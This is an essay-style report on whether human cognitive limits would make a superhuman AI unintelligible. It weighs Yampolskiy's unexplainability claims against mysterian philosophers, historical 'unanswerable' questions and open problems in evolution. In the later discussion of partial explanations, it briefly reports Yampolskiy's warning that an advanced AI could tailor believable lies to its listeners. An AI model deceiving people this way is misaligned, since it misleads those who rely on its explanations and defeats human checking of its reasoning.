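# Whether human intelligence has limits that would make superhuman intelligence unintelligible to people

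## What would it mean for a superhuman intelligence to be unintelligible?

Whether people could understand an intelligence greater than their own is a question about both machines and the human mind. Philosophers have long debated whether the brain, which evolved for survival rather than physics, has limits that no amount of effort would overcome. Mysterianism is the view that it does, and that some questions have natural answers that human minds can never grasp. Its best-known defenders are the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn. Computer scientists face a similar problem with systems that outperform the best people at particular tasks, because they often cannot say how one of these systems reached a given decision.

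The two lines of thought combine into an argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be unintelligible to us:

1. Human intelligence is limited.
2. The unexplained residue in science, meaning what even successful theories leave unexplained, is evidence of this.
3. A limited mind cannot fully grasp what exceeds it.
4. A superhuman machine would exceed us, so we could not understand it.

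This report tests each step separately below, because evidence for one is mostly no help in assessing the others. The claim that human intelligence is limited has little content on its own. Brains are finite and lives are short, and even people who reject the rest of the argument accept that. Pointing to what remains unexplained gives the claim some content, since if the limits are real, inquiry should keep failing somewhere. The argument depends mostly on step 3, though, and the conclusion leaves out that step's qualifier, "fully".

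The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues the last two steps plainly in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He points out that universities select students by examination because some material demands a certain level of ability, and that adults who explain things to small children have to simplify heavily or make something up. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult would be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a small child. Adapting Wittgenstein's remark about a talking lion, he concludes that "if superintelligence explained itself we would not understand it".

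### Results, reasoning and conduct

"Superhuman intelligence" can mean a system that does better than the best people in a single domain, as chess programs have for decades, or one that does better in nearly all domains. Yampolskiy means the broad kind. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is easy to explain and concentrates on a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted domains. The four-step argument's conclusion is also about the broad kind, but much of the evidence has to come from narrow systems, because people have had years to study those.

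It also matters whether people would fail to understand the system's results, its reasoning, or its conduct. Its results are what it produces, such as a theorem it proves, a molecule it proposes, or a move it plays. Its reasoning is the process inside the machine that led to the result. Its conduct is what it will do next, in situations nobody has tried, and for what purpose.

Yampolskiy's examples show that people can understand a result without understanding how it was reached. He writes that a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by displaying the checkmate that the sacrifice forces in twelve moves. This meets his standard for an ideal explanation, which is a proof that the decision was correct. But a player who follows all twelve moves learns only that the sacrifice works, not how the program found it. Human face recognition is similar. Most people cannot explain how they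 recognise a face, but the result does not puzzle them. If someone recognises an aunt at the door, anyone else who knows her can confirm it.

Sometimes people want the reasoning itself. Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, which are adjusted in training. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be accurate but of no use to a person. Cutting it down to the two most important facts would make it readable but inaccurate, since the other 98 also counted and a decision based on two alone might have gone the other way. He calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

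Yampolskiy also claims, in *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that nobody can predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even knowing its final goals. Its overall success may still be predictable. A club player facing a strong chess program cannot say what its next move will be, but can say with great confidence who will win. Yampolskiy allows for this kind of prediction, and his 2019 post at Mind Matters ends by conceding that "we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design". But the chess forecast depends on knowing what the program aims at, and people might not know that about a system operating in the wider world.

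People confuse understanding something with being able to predict, check or use it. Someone with a tide table can predict when a beach will be under water without knowing why the sea rises. Anyone can check that a finished sudoku has each digit once in every row, column and box without knowing how the solver got there. Using something takes even less knowledge, and people reheat soup in microwave ovens all their lives without knowing how the oven warms it. It is also possible to understand something without being able to predict it, as when a physicist understands how a die tumbles but can't tell how it will land.

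"We could not understand it" could refer to a machine's reasoning, its results or its conduct. A machine's reasoning could be opaque even though people check and use its results every day. Conduct is harder to check than a proof, which stays the same while people go over it. The conduct that matters most has not happened yet, and what a system did last year is only indirect evidence of what it will do in a new situation.

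### Cognitive closure

"Unintelligible" might mean very difficult to understand or permanently impossible to understand. Philosophers call the permanent condition cognitive closure, which McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* defined in 1989. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". M is likewise closed to a theory T if it has no means of coming to understand T. In McGinn's examples, a monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, but the monkey presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron. McGinn used the definition to argue that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness, but the definition does not depend on that argument.

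In this sense, a kind of mind is always closed to some particular thing. McGinn says that representational power "is not all or nothing", so a mind closed to one property can be open to another. A mind may also recognize a problem without being able to solve it, as often happens with children. He also allows that closure may be relative. An armadillo can't grasp elementary arithmetic but a person can, whereas no possible mind could solve an absolutely closed problem. The four-step argument needs relative closure, because it requires something that a machine can grasp and people cannot.

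A footnote by McGinn casts doubt on that argument. He says that even a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit he has in mind. Our descendants could have much bigger frontal lobes and still face it, so long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection, as we do. If he is right, cognitive closure has little to do with how intelligent a mind is. A machine could outthink everybody in nearly every domain and still have the same blind spots as its builders, while a fairly unintelligent machine might be closed to us because it formed concepts in a different way. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that superhuman machines would work with concepts people cannot grasp. That may be true, but it does not follow from the machines being more intelligent than people.

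### What kind of limit?

McGinn's definition treats grasping a property and understanding a theory as much the same thing. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), two philosophers and a physicist who are critics of mysterianism, point out this weakness in *The end of science?* and distinguish representational access from imaginative understanding. Representational access is the ability to form a correct theory of something, whether or not the theory feels comprehensible. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a theory one already has.

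Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. On each square face, two coordinates vary (there are six possible pairs) and the other two are each fixed at 0 or 1 (four ways), so there are 6 × 4 = 24 faces. A schoolchild can follow these sums, and the answers are certain, but it is doubtful that anyone can picture a tesseract the way everybody can picture a cube.

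Physicists cannot imagine curved space-time as easily as a falling apple, yet satellite positioning in phones depends on the theory that describes it. Boudry and colleagues conclude that bewilderment is weak evidence of cognitive closure, because scientists have been bewildered by theories that turned out to be correct, especially quantum mechanics. They accuse McGinn of claiming that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible and then supporting this by describing how confused the subject makes us feel.

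The limits of human understanding also depend on whether we mean one unaided brain or many brains working with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and each other. People can't see ultraviolet light, but detectors have made that limit unimportant for science. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, and they credit the understanding to the scientific community as a whole. One could object that a community doesn't literally understand something if none of its members do. If so, things that no single person understands are already a normal part of science, and a machine that no single person understood would be less novel than the argument suggests.

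Mysterians tend to write as though inquiry will one day reach a hard limit, past which no effort helps. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is more likely, where each advance takes more effort than the last but there is no particular point at which progress becomes impossible. They admit that they cannot rule out an abrupt end.

These distinctions come from one side of the dispute, but people who believe in fixed limits need them too, because without them the claim that a superhuman intelligence would be unintelligible can mean very different things. One unaided person would almost certainly struggle to get an intuitive feel for a superhuman machine's theories, as people already do with tesseracts. It is far harder to show that all of humanity, with every instrument it will ever build, could never form a correct theory of something the machine knows, though this would be very important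 if true.

The stronger claim also risks being settled by definition. An extended mind includes the computers people use as aids, so if the superhuman machine itself counts as an aid, everything it knows is already within the extended mind. For the claim to have any content, people must themselves understand something, even if each of them understands only a part.

### Knowing without comprehending

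Theologians long ago discussed many of the same questions about God. McGinn compares his own position with that of theologians who conceded that they could not understand certain properties of God. The most useful theologian here is Thomas Aquinas, who discussed the matter in the thirteenth century in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the part available in English as New Advent's *Question 12. How God is known by us*.

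Aquinas begins with an image that would suit step 3. A bat cannot see the sun, the most visible of all things, because its light is too strong. Some people had inferred that no created mind could see what God is, but Aquinas rejects the inference. He holds that natural reason can know that God exists and what must belong to God as the first cause of everything, and that the blessed, with the help of grace, see God's essence. He also holds that no created mind can comprehend God, even when it sees that essence.

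Aquinas uses "comprehend" in a strict sense, meaning to know a thing as perfectly as it can be known. Someone who can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles comprehends that truth, while someone who accepts it because learned people teach it does not, even though no part of the proposition is hidden from him. Knowledge that falls short of comprehension comes in degrees. A strong intellect draws many conclusions at once from a single principle, while a weaker one "needs things to be explained to him separately". The weaker intellect is slower and sees less of how things are connected, but Aquinas does not suppose that it learns nothing.

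He argues that no finite mind can comprehend God, because God is infinite, and so infinitely knowable, and a finite mind cannot know anything infinitely. A machine is finite, so if machines are incomprehensible, it must be for some other reason.

Yampolskiy's argument shifts between two senses of understanding that Aquinas keeps apart. He defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility, for any human, of "completely understanding" a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions, which is close to the strict sense. He later drops "completely" and concludes that we would not understand a superintelligence that explained itself. But people can understand a great deal about something without understanding it completely. Biologists cannot account exactly for everything that happens inside a living cell, yet they know how it copies its DNA, what will kill it and how to make it produce insulin.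 By the strict standard, other people are incomprehensible too. Yampolskiy largely accepts this. He calls people "black boxes" who make up reasons for their decisions afterwards, and he thinks unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, unexplainability does not distinguish superhuman machines from people.

One of Yampolskiy's examples suggests the opposite. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults may talk about a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, or about a stork. Yampolskiy treats both as answers adults give when the real one is too hard. The seed-and-egg answer is incomplete but true, however, and a child who believes it knows something about reproduction.

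A better argument for his view is that the child cannot tell which of the two stories is true. People who relied on a machine's simplified explanations might be in the same position, and Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to its listeners. Partial understanding can also miss what matters, like the 98 facts left out of the mortgage summary. I think these worries are serious, but they depend on whether people can check an explanation and on what it omits, and knowing that people's understanding is incomplete doesn't settle either question.

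The best-known statement of the suspicion behind this argument comes from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in *Possible Worlds* (1927) that the universe is "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can ...". He thought that evolution had confined human thought, and in the book's title essay he described man as "only a little freer than a barnacle" (online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2016).

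The barnacles in that essay, however, develop a working theory of a world they cannot imagine. Haldane imagines them as philosophers fixed to their rocks, who can touch only what is within reach of their arms and who see everything further off as flat "visions". By comparing notes, one group learns to use the directions in which two barnacles see a vision to calculate the direction in which a third will see it. Their theory contains an extra coordinate that they call distance. No barnacle can imagine a three-dimensional world, and none takes the idea seriously, but the calculations are correct. In the terms of Boudry and colleagues, the barnacles have representational access without imaginative understanding, and they gained that access by pooling their observations.

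Haldane thought biologists like himself were in a similar position. They tended to contradict themselves when they described what an organism was, yet some had "a very shrewd idea" of how one would behave. Even if the universe is queerer than anyone can suppose, people might still be able to calculate how it behaves. Haldane only suspected that it was that queer, and showing it would take evidence that there are things human inquiry cannot reach.

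## Do unanswered questions in science, such as those about evolution, show a limit of the human mind?

Step 2 of the argument offers evidence of that kind. Some questions have stayed open for a century or more while the sciences around them advanced. One explanation is that human minds cannot form the ideas needed to answer them. But questions can also stay open for other reasons, just as different illnesses can cause the same symptom.

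The best argument that unanswered questions show a limit of the human mind is that science has progressed unevenly. Slow progress in every field would naturally suggest that science is slow. But since the 1870s, biologists have worked out the chemistry of heredity and physicists have worked out the structure of the atom, while researchers using much the same methods have made almost no progress on why a working brain feels anything. One would expect this if the human mind were able to answer some questions and not others.

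### Arguments from what theories leave out

Alfred Russel Wallace, one of the two discoverers of natural selection, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that it could not have produced some of the human mind's powers. He and Darwin agreed that natural selection preserves a variation only if it benefits the creature that has it, and that it raises a species only far enough above its competitors to survive. Yet prehistoric skulls had held brains about as large as modern ones. Wallace put the average brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilised" people in the ratio 10 : 26 : 32, and he thought that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for everything early people needed to do. He could see no use in their lives for the ability to form ideas of infinity, or the abstract notions of number and form behind arithmetic and geometry.

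Much of this rests on Victorian prejudice. Wallace supposed that the peoples he called savages hardly reasoned about anything beyond their senses, and he compared their hunting with that of wolves and jaguars. But foragers reason a great deal, for instance when they work out from a few prints which animal passed, how long ago and whether it was hurt. Even without the prejudice, a puzzle remains, since it is hard to believe that anybody in the Stone Age raised more children because they understood infinity.

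Wallace's preferred answer to the puzzle was that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers guided the evolution of wheat. If that was wrong, he thought, some more general law must underlie natural selection, and this law probably "lies too deep for us to discover it". Nothing in the essay supports that last claim. If anything, his evidence counts against it, because he had just argued that people have far more mental power than survival required.

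Wallace was just as confident about hair. He called it "absolutely certain" that natural selection could not have removed the fur from the human body, because people all over the world cover their backs against rain and cold. Most biologists now think that bare skin helped early humans lose heat by sweating in hot, open country. Wallace was certain because he had not thought of any benefit to losing fur.

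A modern version of Wallace's puzzle leads to a gloomier conclusion. Brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, so a species should have no more mental ability than its way of life makes worth the energy. The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, infers that people probably lack some of the abilities needed to describe physical reality fully. This inference holds only if the missing abilities neither helped foragers survive nor came as side effects of abilities that did.

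Wolpert recognizes that the same reasoning seems to rule out the science people already have. He asks why an ape from the savanna can do particle physics, when the ability has no evident benefit there and probably has a drawback. The ability might have met some hidden need of that way of life, or it might be a by-product or a fluke, and he does not claim to know which. The answer matters a good deal to his inference, because if the ability to do physics is a by-product of the ability to track animals and get on with neighbours, nobody can tell from the needs of foragers what other abilities came with it.

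In his book *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Nagel made the best-known recent case that Darwinian theory leaves something out. According to the London Review of Books' review, he thinks the theory cannot deal with consciousness, the origin and evolution of life, the power of reason, or the sense that values are real. Nagel finds it incredible that chance and selection alone led to creatures who do science and philosophy. He concludes that the accepted theory is false, not that people are unable to understand how such creatures arose. He sketches a replacement in which nature has a built-in tendency to produce life and minds.

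Critics mostly attacked Nagel's view of what an explanation has to do. Nagel wants a theory on which life and consciousness were likely to appear, but Times Higher Education's review of *Mind and Cosmos* objects that an unlikely event may have an explanation too. If a bridge falls only because five improbable faults coincided, engineers can still explain exactly why it fell. The Nation's *Do You Only Have a Brain?* notes that defenders of the Darwinian view also appeal to how extraordinarily fruitful work based on the theory has been. That record is a good reason to keep using the theory, but a weaker reason to expect it to explain consciousness, which differs from the things biologists have explained so far.

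Wallace and Nagel both found fault with a theory, but the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that no theory would ever explain conscious experience, even with the most complete knowledge science could gain. In *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an 1872 lecture to scientists and physicians, he imagined people knowing the position and motion of every atom in a muscle as exactly as astronomers know those of the planets. They would then fully understand how the muscle contracts. The same knowledge of a brain would show which atoms move when someone smells a rose, but not why there is a smell at all. It would fully explain a person in dreamless sleep, but not the first faint image of a dream. He concluded "Ignorabimus", Latin for "we will not know".

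He supported this with the conservation of energy, arguing that every physical cause passes completely into its physical effect, so nothing is left over to produce a feeling. This is not a problem for someone who thinks the feeling is the physical process, because then nothing extra has to be produced. Du Bois-Reymond would answer that he finds it inconceivable how atoms could amount to a feeling. On its own, that is the kind of bewilderment that Boudry and colleagues discount. But he also claimed that no one could work out from a complete list of atomic movements that the brain feels something, and philosophers still debate whether that is true. Pecere (2020), in *Reconsidering the ignorabimus*, connects the lecture with today's "hard problem" of explaining why brain processes come with conscious experience.

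Even if du Bois-Reymond was right, his conclusion gives little support to the argument about machines. He imagined a mind vastly more intelligent than any person, which knows every atom and can calculate its whole future. He held that even this mind could rebuild Julius Caesar atom by atom, with all his memories and ambitions, and never understand how those atoms came to think. On his view, a superhuman machine would not understand it either. This limit is closer to McGinn's absolute closure than to the relative closure that the four-step argument needs.

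### Four reasons why a question stays open

Some questions may be unanswered because people have not had enough time to answer them. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, partly because they first had to invent most of the tools. Questions that await a new instrument or a better theory also belong in this category, so Nagel's complaint, if it is sound, does too.

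A scientific question may remain unanswered because the evidence is gone. For example, nobody knows what language the builders of Stonehenge spoke, because they left no writing. The answer would not be hard to understand, since every child in the area once knew it. But if no trace of the language survives, a superhuman machine could not identify it either.

A question may be unanswered because the calculation is too long. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position, because there are too many possible games to search. A machine with enough computing power might settle this, and people would understand its answer.

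Finally, the human mind may be closed to the answer, even though the evidence exists and the calculation is short enough. Only this last reason supports the four-step argument. All four look the same to people waiting for an answer, so anyone who infers closure has to rule out the other three by examining particular questions in detail.

### Three open questions about evolution

Nobody has explained how ordinary chemistry first produced a system that copied itself accurately enough to evolve. Natural selection explains how life diversified once something existed that could copy itself with occasional errors. All living things that biologists have examined share nearly the same genetic code, which points to a common ancestor, and fossil traces of microbes go back about 3.5 billion years. Chemists have shown that many of the chemical parts of living things can form without life. Since 2000,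 biologists have known that the working core of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in every cell, is made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. This suggests that RNA performed many of the functions in early organisms.

Work in 2025 narrowed the gap a little. In January, scientists studying samples that a NASA spacecraft had collected from the asteroid Bennu reported finding 14 of the 20 amino acids that organisms use to build proteins, along with all five bases that carry genetic information in DNA and RNA. These ingredients were evidently common in the early solar system. Later that year, Matthew Powner's group at University College London got amino acids to attach to RNA in plain water, using the energy in sulphur compounds called thioesters. Cells take a similar step whenever they make a protein, but they need enzymes to do it. Those enzymes are themselves proteins, so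 chemists had long wondered how the process could have started.

The origin of life raises two questions. One is how life could begin, which chemists may answer by making a simple living system in a laboratory. The other is how life did begin on Earth, which may never be answered. Erosion and the movement of the continents have destroyed nearly all rock from the period, and the first self-copying molecules left no fossils. A successful experiment would show one way life could have begun, but not that it began that way. The first question is still open because the research takes time, and the second is open in good part because the evidence is lost, which leaves little for a limit of the human mind to explain.

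The persistence of sexual reproduction is a puzzle because sex looks wasteful. Suppose each mother in a stable population raises two young, on average one daughter and one son. A mutant female that reproduces without males also raises two, but both are daughters who can do the same. Her line doubles every generation while the rest of the population stays the same size. After 20 generations she would have 2²⁰ descendants, a little over a million, if food and space allowed. Asexual females should therefore take over quickly, yet most animals and plants reproduce sexually at least some of the time.

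Biologists have identified several benefits of sex that might outweigh its twofold disadvantage. Sex mixes genes from two parents, which can bring useful mutations together in one descendant and separate them from harmful ones. Michael Desai's group at Harvard showed this in yeast in 2016, when populations that had sex adapted faster than populations that did not. Mixing also produces offspring with new combinations of defences, which helps against parasites that have adapted to the common ones. Biologists still don't know whether these benefits are large enough to outweigh the disadvantage so often and in so many species, or which benefit matters most.

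Species that have long lived without sex can help biologists learn why most others keep it. In 2025 a team led from the University of Cologne described the genome of *Platynothrus peltifer*, a mite whose ancestors seem to have reproduced without sex for about 20 million years. The two copies of each chromosome have evolved separately, which may supply some of the variation that other animals get from sex. This does not settle why other species keep having sex, but it gives biologists an example of a long-lived alternative.

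Cognitive closure is an especially poor explanation here. If the human mind were closed to the answer, biologists should have trouble producing any candidate explanation that makes sense, but they have more than a dozen. They understand all of them and disagree about the sizes of the effects, which are hard to measure in the wild and probably differ between species.

Wallace and Wolpert both asked why humans have the capacity for abstract science. The question can be partly answered. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes, and foragers had plenty of use for language, planning and reasoning about causes. People can also learn skills their ancestors never needed, such as reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a special ability for it, yet nearly every child who is taught to read can learn. The ability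 to read is a by-product of much older abilities. The ability to do abstract mathematics could be one too, and the accumulated tools of culture may explain much of the rest of our capacity for science.

Nobody can yet say which older abilities were needed, or why only one species combined them. Wolpert provisionally supposes that mental ability jumped suddenly about 50,000 years ago. Many archaeologists now doubt this, because engraved pigment and shell beads from Africa are tens of thousands of years older. A gradual build-up would be less puzzling. Wolpert also argues that no other species has science to match ours, since it would have transformed the planet as we have. But he acknowledges that a whale, however clever, has no hands with which to do so. Part of the difference between people and other animals may lie in the body.

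Some abilities used in scientific thinking are older than humanity. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees searching for hidden food changed their minds when stronger evidence favoured another box, and gave less weight to evidence that had turned out to be unreliable. This is far from physics, but it means that the human ability to weigh evidence did not have to evolve from nothing. The later steps are harder to recover, because thoughts leave no fossils and tools are only indirect evidence of them. So the question of how scientific thinking evolved, like that of the origin of life, may stay partly open because evidence is missing, rather than because the human mind couldn't grasp the answer.

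A mysterian could accept all of this, since McGinn's case concerns consciousness and du Bois-Reymond thought that science could in principle explain the origin of life. But in that case the open questions in evolutionary theory are not evidence for step 2, which must be supported by a much shorter list of open questions.

### How much a long wait should count

How long a question has stayed open is some evidence of why it is open, even when nobody can tell directly. A made-up example shows roughly how much. Suppose scientists have just posed a question, and there is a 5% chance that the answer is beyond the human mind and a 20% chance that the necessary evidence is gone. In the remaining 75% of cases, people can answer it, with an even chance of doing so in any 50-year period (a half-life of 50 years). For simplicity, the example ignores the possibility that the answer requires too long a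 calculation.

Suppose 50 years pass without an answer. This was certain to happen if the mind is closed or the evidence lost, and had a 50% chance otherwise. The 75 therefore halves to 37.5, while the 5 and the 20 stay the same. The total is now 62.5, so the probability of closure is 5 ÷ 62.5, or 8%. After 150 years without an answer, the 75 has halved three times, to about 9.4, and the same calculation puts the probability of closure at about 15%.

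| Time without an answer | Closed mind | Evidence lost | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 50 years | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| 150 years | about 15% | about 58% | about 27% |
| Without end | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The longer a question stays open, the more probable closure becomes, so people are not wrong to treat long failure as evidence for it. But the probability that the evidence has been lost rises by the same factor, because both explanations predict that the question will stay open. In this example, lost evidence starts out four times as likely as closure and remains so, which means the probability of closure can never pass 20%, however long the wait.

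Other starting figures can make the result look better for the mysterian. The evidence about consciousness is plainly not lost, since there are billions of living brains to study. If the example drops the possibility of lost evidence and starts with a 5% chance of closure and a 95% chance that the question is answerable, then 150 years of failure, roughly the time since du Bois-Reymond's lecture, raise the chance of closure to about 30%. But this assumes a half-life of 50 years. With a half-life of 100 years, the chance is about 13%, and nobody knows the half-life of a question like this one.

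Lists of unsolved questions can also mislead because some answerable questions stay open for a long time by chance. If 1,000 answerable questions had a half-life of 50 years, meaning that half of those still open were answered every 50 years, about 125 would remain open after 150 years. A book about those 125 could seem to show a limit of the human mind, even though people are able to answer all of them.

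### The record of declared limits

Able people have wrongly declared scientific questions unanswerable. The standard example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people might learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but could never find out their chemical composition. He believed their temperatures would stay hidden too. His reason, which the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* quotes, was that any investigation of the stars must come down to simple visual observation.

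Comte was nearly right about that, since astronomers did go on studying the stars by their light, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it. A prism spreads starlight into a band of colours crossed by dark lines, and each chemical element causes lines at its own wavelengths. If lines in sunlight match those that an element produces in a laboratory flame, the element is present in the Sun. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) recounts that Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun this way in 1859 and added iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium within a few years. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some 50 stars. Comte could have had a hint of this much earlier, because Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the lines in sunlight by 1814 and had shown by 1823 that the spectra of bright stars differ from one another.

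Detecting iron in a star did not tell astronomers how much iron it contained, and Hearnshaw says progress on that question stalled for about half a century. The strength of a spectral line depends on temperature and pressure as well as on the amount of the element, and astronomers could not separate these effects without a theory of the atom. They needed the discovery of the electron, then quantum theory, then Meghnad Saha's 1920 theory of how atoms lose electrons in hot gas. In 1925, Cecilia Payne used Saha's work to estimate the relative amounts of 18 elements in the stars. She found that hydrogen and helium far outweigh the rest, a result so unexpected that she doubted it herself. Reliable figures came about a century after Comte's prediction. An observer in 1900 could have looked at decades of failure and concluded that Comte was right, at least about quantities.

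His error does not directly refute mysterianism, because he thought only that the facts were out of reach, and did not doubt that people could understand them if they had them. But proving him wrong took new ideas as well as a better instrument. Physicists in 1835 did not have those ideas and would have found them bizarre, so the case does show people overcoming a lack of concepts as well as a lack of data.

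Du Bois-Reymond's predictions have held up better. In 1880 he expanded his two limits into a list of seven "world riddles" and called three of them permanently insoluble.

| Riddle | His verdict in 1880 | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The nature of matter and force | Insoluble | Physicists describe how matter behaves in great detail; philosophers dispute what it is apart from that |
| The origin of motion | Insoluble | Cosmologists trace motion back to a hot, dense early universe, whose own origin is unknown |
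| The origin of life | Soluble in principle | Open, with many partial results |
| The apparent purpose in nature | Soluble in principle | Natural selection explains it in living things |
| The origin of simple sensations | Insoluble | Open |
| Thought and the origin of language | Soluble in principle | Machines can reason and use language; how human language began is unknown |
| Free will | Undecided | Disputed |

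After nearly 150 years, none of the three riddles he called insoluble has an agreed and complete answer, while one of those he called soluble has largely been solved. His predictions have held up fairly well, which critics who mention only Comte leave out.

Physicists have, however, answered the part of the first riddle that du Bois-Reymond stated precisely. In 1872 he complained that nobody could even guess how the various elements came from one kind of matter, and that it would take a "philosopher's stone" to turn one into another. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported experiments in which, as physicists soon understood, nitrogen turned into oxygen. Physicists went on to explain all the elements as different combinations of protons, neutrons and electrons. They have not answered what matter is in itself, apart from anything it does. Theories in physics describe what things do, so no discovery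 in physics could answer that question, whoever made it. A question may stay open because of how people have framed it, and in that case it doesn't show that the human mind is too weak to find the answer.

The riddle about sensation is different because it concerns something familiar to everybody, and it remains the best evidence for step 2. Du Bois-Reymond suspected that it might not be a separate riddle. The simplest hypothesis, he said, was that anyone who understood what matter is would also understand how matter can feel and think, although he saw no way to find out. If so, there are only two insoluble riddles instead of three.

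People who believe in fixed limits have a fair reply to stories like Comte's: answering some questions doesn't show that every question can be answered. When someone answers a question that a philosopher had declared unanswerable, the philosopher is proved wrong, but a question that really is unanswerable looks the same as one that needs more time. A history of science would therefore contain many refuted limits and hardly any confirmed ones, even if there were a great deal that human minds could not understand.

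But the reply shows only that closure remains possible, and gives no reason to believe in it. Some declared limits have become generally accepted because people had an argument for why success was impossible. Du Bois-Reymond compared a mechanical explanation of the mind to a perpetual-motion machine, which would run forever without fuel. Physicists today reject such machines mainly because they would break the law of conservation of energy, not because inventors tried for centuries to build one and always failed.

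## Does an evolved mind have to be closed to some truths?

Mysterians believe that biology supports the claim that the human mind is closed to some truths. The brain is an evolved organ, and evolved organs do some things well and others badly or not at all. The human gut can digest meat but not grass, and by the same reasoning the human brain should be able to understand some things but not others. But showing that the brain has limits isn't enough to show that there are truths people can never grasp, and mysterians disagree about what else the argument needs.

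### A mind with a fixed design

Chomsky divides the questions that puzzle people into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them. He draws an analogy with language, arguing that children learn to speak quickly, from patchy evidence, because they are born expecting a language to have a certain kind of structure. The same expectations would stop them from learning a language with a very different structure. If people discover scientific theories in a similar way, a truth that required an unfamiliar kind of theory might be out of reach. Chomsky regards this as a truism. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes him as expecting human understanding to have "fixed scope and limits, like any other natural object".

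Experiments on language give this some support. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* credits the linguist Andrea Moro with showing that some languages are impossible for the brain. In a brain-scanning study published in 2003, Moro and his colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that no known language follows, such as always putting the word for "not" after the third word of a sentence. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in grammar, increased as people learned the real rules but not the invented ones. Yet people did learn the invented rules, presumably by treating them as a puzzle, so a limit on one mental faculty is not always a limit on the whole mind.

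In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, the philosopher Michael Vlerick (2017) argues that Chomsky and Fodor mistake constraints for limits. A constraint steers people towards some ways of representing the world, while a limit would make some part of the world impossible for them to represent. He accepts that some representations may be unavailable to human minds, but the same thing can often be represented in more than one way. In the 1920s Werner Heisenberg described atoms with tables of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger described them with waves, and the two theories turned out to be equivalent. A physicist who could never follow Heisenberg's version could still learn the same physics from Schrödinger's. Nothing guarantees that every part of nature can be described in a way people can follow, so Vlerick's distinction blocks Chomsky's inference from constraints to limits without proving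 that the human mind is open to everything.

Physicists have already overcome one inborn expectation. Vlerick describes experiments in which infants aged three to eight months looked longer at events that seemed physically impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. Infants also expect one object to move another only by touching it. Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the Earth across empty space, violates this expectation, and Newton himself found the idea absurd.

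Chomsky treats the episode as evidence of a limit. In an essay on chomsky.info, he writes that some features of the material world turned out to be "inconceivable to us" but real, and that Newton spent the rest of his life looking for a way to avoid this conclusion. Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) takes its title from David Hume, who judged that Newton had lifted the veil from some mysteries of nature while exposing the imperfections of the mechanical philosophy. That philosophy explained everything by contact.

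Chomsky has a point, since physicists after Newton largely stopped asking for a mechanism they could picture and settled for a theory they could use. That theory was good enough for astronomers to work out in 1846 where to look for an unknown planet, and they found Neptune. Einstein later replaced Newton's pull across empty space with curved space-time, which is no easier to picture but made the theory more accurate. People's theories of gravity improved even though they still couldn't imagine how it worked, so the case is poor evidence that their minds were closed to the truth about it.

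### Thoughts that cannot be built

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with a fixed set of basic concepts cannot think some thoughts. He called this epistemic boundedness, which McGinn (2014) mentions in *Mysterianism Revisited* as an earlier name for much the same view as his own. On Fodor's account, people build complex thoughts out of simpler concepts, and the simplest ones are inborn, so a creature born without a basic concept cannot form any thought that requires it.

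The argument's weak point is its claim that basic concepts are inborn. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's work, Dennett (1991) complains that on this view Aristotle was born with the concepts of an aeroplane and an electron but never used them. If people can acquire new basic concepts by learning a language or a science, the set of basic concepts is not fixed and the argument fails.

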